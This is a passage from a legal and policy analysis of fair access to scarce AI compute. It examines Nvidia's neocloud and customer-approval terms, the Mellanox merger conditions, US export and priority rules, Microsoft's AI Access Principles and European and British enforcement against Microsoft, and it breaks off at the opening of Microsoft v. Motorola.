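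Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, reported that the US Department of Justice was still pursuing a years-long antitrust investigation of Nvidia's wider practices. The Department could not sue Nvidia simply for breaking the spokesperson's promise, but it could use the promise as evidence. If internal e-mails showed Nvidia moving OpenAI up the queue because it held a stake in the company, the public denial would make it harder for Nvidia to claim that everyone had understood this as normal business.

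Nvidia's financial tie to OpenAI has meanwhile changed. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, describes a guarantee by Nvidia, capped at $105 billion, on the value of Ohio data centres that OpenAI is to use. Nvidia will lose money if the buildings turn out to be worth much less than planned, which is most likely if OpenAI does badly. The guarantee does not cover OpenAI's rent. Allensworth's worry about incentives applies to a guarantee as much as to a shareholding, but the spokesperson's statement covered only an "equity stake".

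### The sales-law rule on shortages

Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law whose chapter on sales every state except Louisiana has adopted, requires sellers to share scarce goods fairly in some shortages. It excuses a seller that cannot deliver what it has sold because of an event that both sides had assumed would not happen, such as a war, an embargo or the sudden closure of a main supplier. If the event removes only part of the seller's capacity, the seller must divide what is left among its customers in a "fair and reasonable" way and tell each of them how much to expect.

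Suppose Nvidia has contracts to deliver 60,000 chips to one cloud company and 40,000 to another, and an earthquake in Taiwan halves its supply. Dividing the remaining chips in proportion to the contracts gives them 30,000 and 20,000. Neither can sue for the missing half, though each may refuse the reduced share and cancel. The seller has some freedom in how it divides the goods. It may include regular customers who have no contract at the time, and it may keep some of the goods for its own manufacturing, which would let a chip maker that also builds servers lawfully reserve chips for itself.

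The rule probably does not apply to the ordinary scarcity of AI chips, because it is a defence for sellers who have failed to deliver. A company that meets all its contracts owes nobody a fair share of its remaining supply. If a start-up asks Nvidia for 5,000 chips and is told that the next two years are sold out, it has no contract for the rule to cover.

The seller must also not have expected the shortage. In Roth Steel v. Sharon Steel (1983), Sharon blamed its late deliveries during a steel boom on shortages of raw materials. A federal appeals court refused to excuse it because it had accepted far more orders than it could fill when supplies were already tight. Sharon had also sent steel to a subsidiary that resold it at higher prices, which the court did not consider a fair way to divide it. Demand for AI chips has exceeded supply for years, so a chip maker that oversold in 2026 would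 be in Sharon's position. Its customers could then claim full damages for the missing chips, which is better for them than a fair share of a reduced supply.

American sales law can excuse a seller that fails to deliver because it is obeying a government order, even a foreign one. When the United States restricted a type of chip that Nvidia had already sold to Chinese companies, this rule could have excused Nvidia for not delivering it. China's competition authority has so far taken a different view.

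### Approving other companies' customers

In July 2026 Nvidia gave itself a more direct say over who gets compute. In a company blog post, finance chief Colette Kress presented a new way to help AI companies that could not raise the money for their own hardware. Smaller cloud companies, known as neoclouds, buy Nvidia systems and rent them to developers. Nvidia supports the neoclouds' credit so that banks will lend to them, and takes a share of the rent on top of the price of the chips. Kress described this income as recurring and linked to usage, according to Quartz (2026).

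As part of this programme, called the AI Compute Partnership, Nvidia promises to rent capacity that the cloud company cannot let to anyone else, which guarantees the cloud company a minimum income. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing* (2026) found that in some agreements Nvidia receives a share of revenue only once revenue passes a set threshold. In October, Dina's *Huang* (2026) relayed an estimate that Nvidia had more than $170 billion in total at stake in neoclouds.

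At the end of August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had paused some of these deals. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*, Nvidia had told some cloud companies that they could lease the chips only to customers it approved. 凤凰网 added that Nvidia also wanted them to spread the capacity over several small AI start-ups instead of giving it to one large customer. Some cloud companies objected that choosing customers was their own business, and some Nvidia employees warned partners that the terms might attract antitrust investigators.

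An Nvidia spokesperson denied that the company had halted the programme, telling Tom's Hardware that the model was "still in place" and was evolving because of high demand. This does not really contradict the Journal, since individual deals could be on hold while the programme continued. The spokesperson did not deny that Nvidia had asked to approve the cloud companies' customers, which is the claim that bears on fair access.

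Nvidia has respectable reasons for wanting such a power. It pays if the capacity stands empty, so it has an interest in whether the tenants can pay, and ten small tenants are less likely to leave at once than one big one. Start-ups that would otherwise be outbid by OpenAI might get chips. Nvidia also has to keep restricted chips away from buyers the US government has barred, which is difficult when it cannot see who rents them.

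If Nvidia can approve or reject a cloud company's customers without published criteria, it can refuse a developer for any reason, including that the developer is moving to Google's chips or competes with a company Nvidia has invested in. The refused developer has no contract with Nvidia and may never learn who turned it down. A cloud company that depends on Nvidia for both chips and credit is unlikely to complain on the developer's behalf.

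Nvidia's treatment of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how a supplier can cut off a customer on security grounds without any public procedure. Teter told the committees that he put Megaspeed on Nvidia's no-sell list in October 2025, after Nvidia failed to get into one of Megaspeed's Malaysian sites to check on the chips. Megaspeed was not on any government blacklist at the time. Nvidia did not tell the US government about the decision, and it did not tell all of its server makers. Stopping sales to a company suspected of diverting chips to China may well have been right, but an innocent customer in the same position would have had no independent body to ask for a review.

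If the Department of Justice or a cloud company challenged the approval terms, a court would probably weigh their harm to competition against their business benefits. American judges have used that test since Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania (1977) for most limits a supplier puts on where and to whom its buyers may resell. Nvidia's large market share would make the case easier to start than most. The result would still depend on evidence that the terms had kept rivals out. If the Journal was right, Nvidia stopped or changed the terms within two months, before anyone could collect much of that evidence.

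### The Mellanox conditions

Nvidia's commitments to China are much more specific than anything it has told its customers. In March 2019 it agreed to buy Mellanox, whose equipment connects thousands of processors to work on one job. The US and the European Union cleared the deal without conditions, as AIwire's *China OK's Nvidia Acquisition of Mellanox* (2020) noted. Mellanox sold a lot in China, so the deal also needed approval from China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), whose review took almost a year. According to Caixin Global (2020), SAMR found that Nvidia held over 95% of the Chinese market for graphics processors, the chips used for AI, and over 90% worldwide.

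SAMR feared that a company selling both the processors and the links between them could squeeze out makers of either. In April 2020 it approved the deal with seven conditions and published five. As EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* (2026) set them out, Nvidia and Mellanox had to:

1. sell their products separately, without forcing customers to buy them together or imposing unreasonable terms;
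2. keep supplying China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms;
3. keep Nvidia's processors working with other companies' networking equipment, and Mellanox's equipment with other companies' processors;
4. keep Mellanox's open-source commitments for the software through which processors exchange data;
5. protect the confidential information that competing manufacturers have to share with them.

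The list covers much that the word "fair" alone leaves out. A chip supplier could hurt a rival while still selling to it at list price, either by making its products work badly with the rival's or by passing information from the rival's technical queries to its own engineers. The third and fifth conditions address these tactics directly. The second, the FRAND condition, covers both Nvidia's processors and Mellanox's equipment.

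After six years, Nvidia could ask SAMR to lift the conditions, and SAMR would decide based on the state of competition. The six years ended in April 2026, but the conditions bind Nvidia until SAMR formally removes them (Stan, 2026, *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval*). This suits customers better than a fixed end date, since a supplier could simply wait for that date to pass, but it also leaves the supplier bound for as long as the regulator likes.

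The two unpublished conditions became a political issue in Washington in December 2026. After Teter's interview, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, announced in Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026) that Nvidia had made a "secret agreement" not to bring critical technology to the United States. But in the transcript, released five days later, Teter said Nvidia had agreed to keep Mellanox's engineers and operations in Israel, which it had intended to do anyway, according to ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026). He thought SAMR feared that a Mellanox run from America would fall under American control. Associated Press' *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026) quotes him as saying the Chinese did not want Nvidia to "turn Mellanox technology into U.S. technology"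 in a way that ended their access.

Experts told CBS News that keeping merger conditions confidential was unusual, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'Secret' Nvidia-China deal for Mellanox reportedly included thousands of GPUs*. Secrecy also defeats one of the main purposes of a fairness commitment, because customers cannot notice a supplier breaking a term they don't know exists.

### Between two governments

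SAMR wanted Chinese customers to keep getting Nvidia's products on equal terms, but from October 2022 the American government forbade Nvidia to sell them its best chips. That rule restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made a version of its A100 processor for China with that speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 the government tightened the rule to cover such slower versions, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too.

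SAMR opened an investigation in December 2024. On 15 September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken both China's competition law and the Mellanox conditions, but gave almost no detail. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*, Nvidia has since said in its regulatory filings that the finding concerns its compliance with US export controls, which oblige it to supply less powerful products in China. SAMR had not published a final decision by early December 2026.

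Whether Nvidia discriminated depends on whom its Chinese customers are compared with. Every Chinese company could buy the same weakened chips, so Nvidia can say that it treated its Chinese customers alike. But Chinese companies got a slower product than American ones, or none. The published condition requires supply to the Chinese market on non-discriminatory terms, which could support either reading. Nvidia's better argument is that no supplier can promise to break the law of its home country, and that everybody involved in 2020 knew it. SAMR does not have to accept that argument, and Chinese law lets it fine a company up to 10% of a year's sales for some breaches of the merger rules.

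The timing suggests that SAMR's choice was not purely legal. The finding came out during trade talks between the United States and China in which technology was a major subject (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A month earlier, Chinese officials had been urging companies to avoid the H20, which left the government in a weak position to complain that those companies could not get enough of it. The drawback for customers of a pledge that only a government can enforce is that the government decides whether to act, and its reasons may have little to do with them.

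Payments for export licences then added to the problem. Fortune (2025) described the H20 as a chip designed to comply with US rules. In August 2025, the Trump administration agreed to license it in return for 15% of the revenue. Teter testified that Nvidia never paid that share on the small number of H20s it shipped. When talks moved on to the more powerful H200, President Trump considered shares from 5% to 25%, and Huang told him that 25% would make the sales unviable.

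Such a fee conflicts with fair pricing. If Nvidia sells a chip for $30,000 and the government takes 25% of the revenue from Chinese sales, Nvidia would have to charge a Chinese buyer $40,000 to keep $30,000. That is a third more than an American pays for the same chip. With a 15% fee, the price would be about $35,300. Nvidia could instead charge everyone $30,000, but under the 25% fee it would keep only $22,500 from each Chinese sale and would have good reason to serve Chinese buyers last.

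The licences also carried conditions on how customers used the chips. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Nvidia had not yet accepted a US demand that it check its customers to keep H200s from China's military. Teter said that, at a US official's request, he had sent the draft terms to ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent and passed their objections on to US officials. The chairmen of the two committees later criticised him for helping Chinese companies negotiate the security terms, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026). Yet a supplier bound to offer reasonable terms in China could hardly have avoided asking its customers whether they could meet the security terms. A November 2026 rule also extended US controls beyond chip sales to cover remote access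 to chips from China.

### American buyers first

Some members of Congress want to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, as well as restrict exports. The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks proposed in 2025, would have applied to companies seeking a licence to sell these chips to China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company would have had to certify that American buyers had already had the chance to buy the chips, that it had no backlog of American orders, and that it was not giving the foreign buyer a better price. The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress dropped it from the final law that December. Nvidia opposed the proposal, saying that the company never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. Microsoft, one of the customers that would have gained priority, supported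 it.

A narrower version did become law. Under a January 2026 Commerce Department rule, a company that wants to sell H200s to China must show that the sales will not delay American orders, and it may ship China no more than half the volume it ships to American customers.

These rules are incompatible with equal treatment whenever supply runs short. Suppose Nvidia can make 100,000 chips of one type, but American buyers have ordered 90,000 and licensed Chinese buyers have ordered 30,000. Equal treatment would give every buyer five-sixths of its order.

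| | Ordered | Equal shares | American buyers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| American buyers | 90,000 | 75,000 | 90,000 |
| Chinese buyers | 30,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 |

Under the American rule, the Chinese buyers get a third of what they ordered, and SAMR could call that a breach of the Mellanox conditions. If Nvidia shares equally, American buyers wait for 15,000 chips, and the Commerce Department can refuse the licence. Nvidia's only lawful option in America would then breach its commitment in China, unless SAMR made an exception.

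Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the American government can also require companies to fill its priority orders before their other orders. The Act protects a company from paying damages to customers whose orders are delayed as a result. Any American compute provider's promise of equal treatment therefore has an unwritten exception. A provider could at least state that exception by promising to fill government priority orders first and divide the remaining supply equally among its other customers.

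### Arm and the promise regulators refused

Arm designs the processors inside almost every smartphone and many other devices. It does not make chips itself, but licenses the designs to other companies for a fee and a royalty on each chip sold. In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm from the Japanese investment company SoftBank for $40 billion. Many of Arm's licensees competed with Nvidia, and Nvidia promised to keep Arm's open licensing model and its neutrality between customers.

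Licensees worried because the purchase would change Arm's incentives. An independent Arm earns more when any licensee sells more chips. In an invented example, Arm receives a $100 royalty when a rival of Nvidia sells a server processor, and Nvidia makes $2,500 when it sells one of its own. If Nvidia owned Arm and weakened the rival's product, it would lose $100 on each sale the rival lost but make $2,500 each time the buyer chose Nvidia instead, so it would profit if more than one in 25 of those buyers did so. To keep its promise of neutrality, Nvidia would have had to ignore this incentive for as long as it owned Arm.

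Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the deal first and reported in 2021. It was concerned about competition in chips for data centres, cars, games consoles and internet-connected devices. Nvidia offered undertakings about its future conduct, but the CMA concluded that these would not remove its concerns and recommended a fuller investigation. The government ordered one in November.

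The CMA doubted Nvidia's promises because of how Arm's customers depend on Arm. Besides a licence, they need early sight of the next design, engineers who answer their questions, and features that suit their products. Nvidia could have licensed Arm's designs to everyone at unchanged prices, as promised, while giving its own teams the new features six months early. No regulator could list every such tactic in advance for technology that did not yet exist. The CMA's guidance on merger remedies warns of this problem, and adds that promises about conduct are hard to monitor and may distort the market as it changes. An outsider monitoring Arm would have had to judge whether a slow reply to a rival's engineer was deliberate or due to a heavy workload.

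The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal in December 2021. It argued that Nvidia would have both the means and the motive to hold back rivals in data centre processors, in networking chips that take work off those processors, and in driver-assistance systems for cars. It also argued that licensees, who tell Arm about their unreleased products so that it can help with them, might stop doing so once a competitor owned Arm. Arm's designs would then get worse for everybody, even if Nvidia never misused the information. A licensing promise could not solve this problem. Nvidia repeated that it would preserve open licensing for present and future licensees. The Commission continued the case, and Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the sale in February 2022.

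Stopping Nvidia's merger with Arm was a more dependable remedy than a promise, because regulators don't have to supervise how Nvidia runs a company it doesn't own. The remedy was incomplete, though, because an independent supplier can also have disputes with its customers. Arm sued its licensee Qualcomm in 2022 over licence terms, and Qualcomm later complained to competition authorities that Arm was restricting access to its technology.

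SAMR had accepted much the same kind of promise for Mellanox that the CMA and the Commission rejected for Arm, partly because blocking the two deals would have had different effects. The CMA and the Commission wanted Arm to stay independent, and blocking the deal would achieve that. If SAMR had blocked the Mellanox purchase, Chinese customers would still have depended on two foreign companies that had no obligation to them. Approving it with conditions at least gave those customers a commitment to supply.

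A better-drafted promise by Illumina, the leading maker of DNA-sequencing machines, later fared somewhat better in an American court. Illumina bought Grail, a developer of cancer blood tests, in 2021. Grail's rivals needed Illumina's machines, so Illumina offered them 12-year supply contracts with equal access, price limits, audits and binding arbitration. The Federal Trade Commission ordered Illumina to divest Grail anyway, partly because it thought Illumina could still favour Grail in ways the contract did not foresee. In December 2023 a federal appeals court agreed with most of the Commission's case but sent it back because the Commission had required the offer to eliminate the merger's effects on competition completely. The court held that the offer only had to reduce those effects until they were no longer substantial. Two days later Illumina announced that it would divest Grail, so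 the Commission never applied that test to the offer.

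## Microsoft's access principles and the European orders that bound it

Microsoft's fairness pledge is longer and more careful than anything SpaceX or Nvidia has told its customers. On 26 February 2024, at a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona, Microsoft announced eleven AI Access Principles for running its AI data centres. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that AI chips were scarce and expensive and that regulators were asking who would be able to compete. He assured developers on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, that the company would "not tilt the playing field to our advantage".

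### What the principles commit Microsoft to

| Microsoft's promise | What would break it |
|---|---|
| 1. Expand its AI infrastructure so that more models can train and run on it | Nothing definite, as there is no quantity or date |
| 2. Make models and tools broadly available around the world | Nothing definite |
| 3. Offer public APIs, the documented interfaces through which other software can use a model, for models on Azure | Hosting a model without one |
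| 4. Support the mobile phone industry's shared API | Leaving the scheme |
| 5. Let developers sell AI software to Azure customers through Microsoft's marketplace or directly | Blocking a direct sale, or charging a fee for it |
| 6. Not use developers' non-public data to compete with their models | Any such use |
| 7. Let customers export their data easily to another cloud | Obstructing an export |
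| 8–11. Secure its data centres, follow its own Responsible AI Standard, teach AI skills and limit environmental harm | Nothing definite |

The promise about developers' data probably matters most, since a cloud company can learn a lot from a rival's usage figures. But only Microsoft can see which of its employees looked at those figures, so a developer would probably learn of a breach only from a whistleblower or a lawsuit. Smith also softened the promise, writing first that Microsoft does not use such data and then that it avoids using it.

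Microsoft's eleven access principles leave out most of what a rival would want in a shortage. Microsoft promised nothing about the price of compute, delivery dates or notice before it ends a contract. It could keep all eleven principles while giving the newest chips to its own models and OpenAI's and making a competitor wait a year.

All eleven principles are also subject to "objective and effective standards" for obeying the law and protecting the public. This wording is better than Musk's "right steps" because a developer could object to a refusal that rested on no written standard. But Smith did not list the standards or say who would apply them, and the one he described, the Responsible AI Standard, guides Microsoft's own teams.

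Smith named no complaint route, monitor or penalty, and he called the principles self-regulation and a first step. A developer who sued over them would meet the same obstacles as one who sued over Musk's posts, including any whole-agreement clause in its Azure contract. The data promise might have some legal force through the US Federal Trade Commission, whose staff had warned companies that host AI models in January 2024 against quietly breaking their promises about customers' data.

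Reworked, a trade publication about workplace technology, connected the principles with the EU's antitrust scrutiny of Microsoft and the likelihood of more over generative AI. The timing supports that reading. Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral, a French AI developer, on the same day as the principles, and the European Commission said a day later that it would look into the deal. British and European regulators still investigated Microsoft's cloud business despite the principles, as described below.

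Microsoft has marked only one change to the announcement, an update to some statistics the next day, and it does not seem to have reported whether it has kept the principles. Its conduct fits the access promise reasonably well. In 2025 it began offering xAI's Grok models on Azure, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity. But Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic in the same deal, so the sale is weak evidence of how it would treat a rival it had no stake in.

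### The Windows Principles

Smith wrote that Microsoft had drawn on an earlier set of promises, the Windows Principles of 2006. He recalled that after he presented them in Washington, a member of the Federal Trade Commission told him Microsoft would probably have avoided a lot of trouble by adopting them ten years earlier.

In its twelve Windows Principles, Microsoft promised that PC makers could install rival programs, promote them and make them the default, and that it would not retaliate against those who did. It also promised to charge PC makers for Windows from a standard price list that all of them could see, with discounts for volume. A PC maker could compare its bill with the list, which no customer of SpaceX or Nvidia can do.

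Microsoft was giving up less than it seemed, because a 2002 American court order in the government's antitrust case already required much of what the principles promised. The main parts of that order were due to expire in late 2007, and Microsoft offered to keep to the principles after that. The principles also left it free to ship its Internet Explorer browser with every copy of Windows, and a rival browser maker complained to the European Commission about this in 2007.

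### How the Commission priced "reasonable"

By 2006 Microsoft was also under a European order concerning servers, the computers that handle files, printing and log-ins for an office full of PCs. Rival servers could work smoothly with Windows PCs only if their makers knew the protocols, the rules by which Windows machines exchange messages. Sun Microsystems, a server maker, complained in 1998 that Microsoft was withholding them. In March 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to disclose the information on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, but did not set a price.

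The Commission considered the documentation Microsoft first supplied incomplete and inaccurate, and fined the company another €280.5 million in July 2006. The dispute then moved to the royalty.

| Period | Price of the information, without a patent licence |
|---|---|
| Until May 2007 | 2.98% of the rival's revenue from the product |
| May to October 2007 | 0.5% on sales in Europe, 2.98% elsewhere |
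| From 22 October 2007 | A single payment of €10,000 |

At the first rate, a rival selling €100 million of server software a year would have paid almost €3 million annually for the information. The Commission judged that the information was overpriced until the October change.

It reached that judgment by separating the value of the technology from the value of being able to connect to Windows. Under pricing principles that Microsoft had discussed with the Commission, the royalty depended on three questions:

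- Had Microsoft created the protocol itself, or taken it from public sources?
- Was the protocol innovative, or would it have been obvious to a competent engineer?
- What did the market pay for comparable technology, leaving out any extra value that came from Microsoft's dominance?

The Commission examined 173 of the unpatented technologies and found that almost none were innovative. Companies, including Microsoft, were giving away comparable protocols. Most of the royalty was therefore a charge for reaching people who used Windows, like the $20 in the earlier phone example, which a manufacturer pays because it cannot abandon the standard. Microsoft later argued against the same kind of charge when it fought Motorola over patent royalties.

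The test would need changes before a judge could use it for compute. Sending a rival a technical document costs almost nothing, so a price close to zero was plausible. Chips and electricity are expensive, and a server's owner would be allowed to charge rent whether or not the server is innovative. The principle that the price should exclude any value arising from the customer's dependence would still apply, with the rent a new tenant pays as the benchmark.

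On 21 February 2008 Microsoft announced four interoperability principles, promising open connections to its main products, easier movement of data, better support for industry standards and more open dealings with other developers. It put 30,000 pages of protocol documentation online and said it would license the related patents on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, at low rates. The Commission replied that it would welcome genuine interoperability, but noted that Microsoft had made at least four similar statements before.

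Six days later the Commission fined Microsoft €899 million for the earlier royalties, or about €1.84 million a day for 488 days. In 2012 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's reasoning but cut the fine to €860 million. It did so because the Commission had told Microsoft in 2005 that the company could restrict open-source distribution of rivals' products until the court ruled on the 2004 order.

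The 30,000 pages were more useful than most corporate pledges, but Microsoft published them only after four years of orders and fines. Even with a determined regulator, Sun's complaint took almost nine years to produce a reasonable price, and an AI developer that waited that long for compute would be out of business. Samba, an open-source project that lets other servers work with Windows PCs, obtained the documentation for €10,000 two months after Microsoft introduced that fee.

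The Commission also had trouble checking compliance. Its 2004 order required an independent monitor with access to Microsoft's staff and source code. In 2007 the court upheld most of the order but struck out the monitor requirement, because the Commission could not hand its powers of investigation to an outsider or make Microsoft pay for one. A company can still agree to a monitor as part of a settlement.

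### How a commitment decision works

Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main law on enforcing its competition rules, lets the Commission settle a case by making a company's own promises binding. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The Commission opens a case and sends the company a preliminary account of its concerns.
2. The company offers promises that would meet them, without admitting that it broke the law.
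3. The Commission publishes a summary of the case and the promises, and gives competitors and customers at least a month to comment. Officials call this the market test.
4. The company usually improves its offer. The Commission consults the national competition authorities and then adopts a decision that makes the promises binding, often for a fixed number of years.
5. The Commission closes the case without ruling on whether the company broke the law.
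6. If the company breaks a promise, the Commission can reopen the case, fine the company up to 10% of its yearly turnover, or charge it a daily penalty until it complies.

After a breach, the Commission has to prove only that the company broke its promise. It doesn't have to prove that the company is dominant or that anyone was harmed, which are the hardest parts of an ordinary refusal case against a compute provider. The company can also promise more than the Commission could have ordered, as the Court of Justice accepted in a 2010 case about the diamond producer Alrosa. But a company will offer binding promises only if it fears losing the original case, and a cloud provider with a quarter of the market may not fear that.

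Microsoft did fear losing the case over its browser. Opera, a Norwegian browser maker, complained in December 2007 that Microsoft was using Windows to push Internet Explorer on people, and the Commission sent Microsoft its objections in January 2009. Microsoft offered to show European Windows users a choice screen with several browsers to install. An early version listed the leading browsers alphabetically by company, which would have put Apple's first. After rivals objected, Microsoft agreed to list them in random order. In December 2009, the Commission made the promise binding for five years.

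When Microsoft's browser choice screen appeared in early 2010, outside programmers tested how it shuffled the browsers and found that the order was not random. Microsoft corrected the code within days. The mistake was easy to find because anyone could load the screen repeatedly and count how often each browser appeared in each position.

Microsoft's next failure lasted 14 months, from May 2011 until the Commission raised it in July 2012. Microsoft did not show the browser choice screen on PCs running an updated version of Windows 7, and about 15 million people missed it. In December 2011, Microsoft told the Commission that it was complying. It attributed the omission to a technical error by its engineers. Users were unlikely to complain about a screen they had never seen, and the Commission had relied on Microsoft to report on its own compliance.

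In March 2013 the European Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, the Commission's first fine for breaking a commitment decision. After a reduction for Microsoft's help with the investigation, the fine was about 1% of its turnover, or €37 for each user who missed the browser choice screen. Microsoft's board had already cut chief executive Steve Ballmer's bonus, partly because of the failure to show the screen. The fine went to the EU's budget, so Opera and the other browser makers got nothing from it.

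The Commission demanded more supervision in its next settlement with Microsoft, which concerned the meeting and messaging program Teams. Under commitments that became binding in September 2025, a monitoring trustee checks compliance and mediates rivals' complaints about interoperability. If mediation fails, the rival can go to fast-track arbitration.

Microsoft voluntarily extended the Teams commitments to Britain, so British customers have the same promises as French ones. But Britain has left the EU, and the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) notes that the authority cannot enforce the commitments.

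### Britain's voluntary route for cloud services

The CMA began investigating cloud services in October 2023. In July 2025 it found that Microsoft and Amazon each received up to 40% of British spending on cloud services and had significant market power. It blamed egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their clouds, and technical obstacles to combining one company's services with another's. It also found that Microsoft charged Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than it charged customers who ran the same software on Azure.

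The inquiry group could have imposed remedies itself, as the law firm Macfarlanes pointed out. Instead, the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it set binding rules of conduct for them. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to open strategic market status cases on cloud services yet and accepted voluntary steps from both companies.

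Some of the steps are binding because Microsoft and Amazon agreed to write them into British customers' contracts. A customer that switches provider can move its data out free of charge for 180 days, up from 60 at Microsoft and 90 at Amazon. A customer that uses both clouds together pays no more than the cost of moving data between them. If Microsoft charges more than the contract allows, the customer can sue for breach without waiting for the CMA to act or proving that it relied on an announcement.

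These rights would do little for a frontier AI developer. At about five cents a gigabyte, roughly Amazon's list rate for large volumes, moving ten petabytes costs around $500,000, while Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX cost $1.25 billion a month. A developer of that size stays with its supplier because it cannot find enough chips elsewhere.

Microsoft gave way on data transfer fees but made no comparable concession on software prices, where it kept a practice that makes Azure cheaper than its rivals. The CMA said it had not seen material progress on software prices, and gave that as one reason for the formal investigation of Microsoft's business software that it opened in May.

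Tech Policy Press described the cloud commitments as non-binding, which is fair for everything outside the contracts. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller British cloud company, told The Stack that such commitments are hard to enforce. Kip Meek, who had chaired the cloud inquiry, called the CMA's approach sensible. In ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*, Nicky Stewart of the Open Cloud Coalition urged the CMA to act swiftly if the companies fell short. Hansford and Stewart both have a commercial interest, since Civo competes with Azure and Google belongs to the coalition.

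The first progress check came on 16 October 2026. According to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud switching* (2026), both companies had dropped the switching fees and begun linking their data centres directly to rivals'. The CMA wanted them to make it easier to manage log-ins across clouds and to move running systems from one cloud to another. In November it asked cloud developers for evidence on both subjects, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). It plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full cloud investigation.

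That threat gives the companies a reason to keep cooperating. The CMA has also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. One of the CMA's early priorities would be the price of Microsoft's software on rival clouds.

### Europe's gatekeeper rules

The EU has made the two largest cloud services subject to the Digital Markets Act, which sets standing rules for "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses need to reach their customers. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules, and up to 20% for repeated breaches, without first proving an abuse of dominance.

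A service normally qualifies under the Digital Markets Act by size, including having 45 million monthly users in the EU. Amazon Web Services and Azure did not meet the numerical thresholds, partly because a cloud's main customers are companies rather than individuals (The News International, *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The Commission therefore used a slower procedure that weighs other evidence, and opened an investigation of each service on 18 November 2025.

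On 8 December 2026 the European Commission made Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services the first to be designated under the Digital Markets Act. In *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, it reasoned that they are the EU's two largest clouds, that their proprietary features make it hard for businesses to leave, and that their heavy investment in AI strengthens their position. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply.

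The Act probably helps AI developers on Azure most by banning gatekeepers from using business customers' non-public data to compete with them. Microsoft promised much the same in 2024, and from June 2027 the Commission will be able to demand Microsoft's records and fine it. The Act also limits how far gatekeepers can obstruct customers who want to switch.

The Act does not guarantee anyone access to compute. Its duty to give businesses access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not cloud services. Azure could still quote a rival developer a very high price or put it last in the queue for new chips. In November 2025 the Commission opened a third investigation, into whether the Act's rules suit cloud services, and Telecompaper's *Microsoft Azure, AWS to face extra EU competition checks* reported that the Commission was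 still considering additional rules. The Commission is examining unbalanced contract terms, among other practices, and these might eventually include a provider's right to end a contract at short notice.

Microsoft complained that the regulators had ignored Google Cloud's growing power (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). The complaint has some merit for AI. Google is the third-largest company in the general cloud market that the Commission examined, but Epoch AI estimates that it holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute. SpaceX, Oracle and CoreWeave are also outside the rules, so most of the companies that supply Anthropic and OpenAI can still treat the two labs as their contracts allow.

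Amazon said it would challenge its designation in court. A challenge does not suspend the obligations unless a judge orders a suspension. Microsoft asked for a suspension of the 2004 decision and was refused.

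## Microsoft v. Motorola: a licensing promise enforced as a contract

Sun needed almost nine years and the European Commission's help to get reasonable terms from Microsoft. In 2010 Microsoft was the company seeking reasonable terms in a similar dispute in the United States. It sued Motorola for breaking promises that Motorola had made to two other organisations, and won without a regulator's help.

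Motorola owned patents essential to two technical standards and had promised to license them on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. American lawyers call these RAND terms, which means the same as FRAND. The Wi-Fi standard, which Microsoft's Xbox games console uses, came from the IEEE, an association of engineers. H.264, a video compression standard that both the Xbox and Windows use, came from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, working with two other standards bodies.

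### The demand

Microsoft sued Motorola over smartphone patents in October 2010. That same month, Motorola sent Microsoft two letters, one offering a licence for Wi-Fi and the other for video, each at 2.25% of the price of the finished product. Motorola kept the offers open for 20 days. Judge James Robart of the federal court in Seattle later estimated that the Wi-Fi offer amounted to $6 to $8 per Xbox. Microsoft was paying just under $3 for the console's entire Wi-Fi chip.

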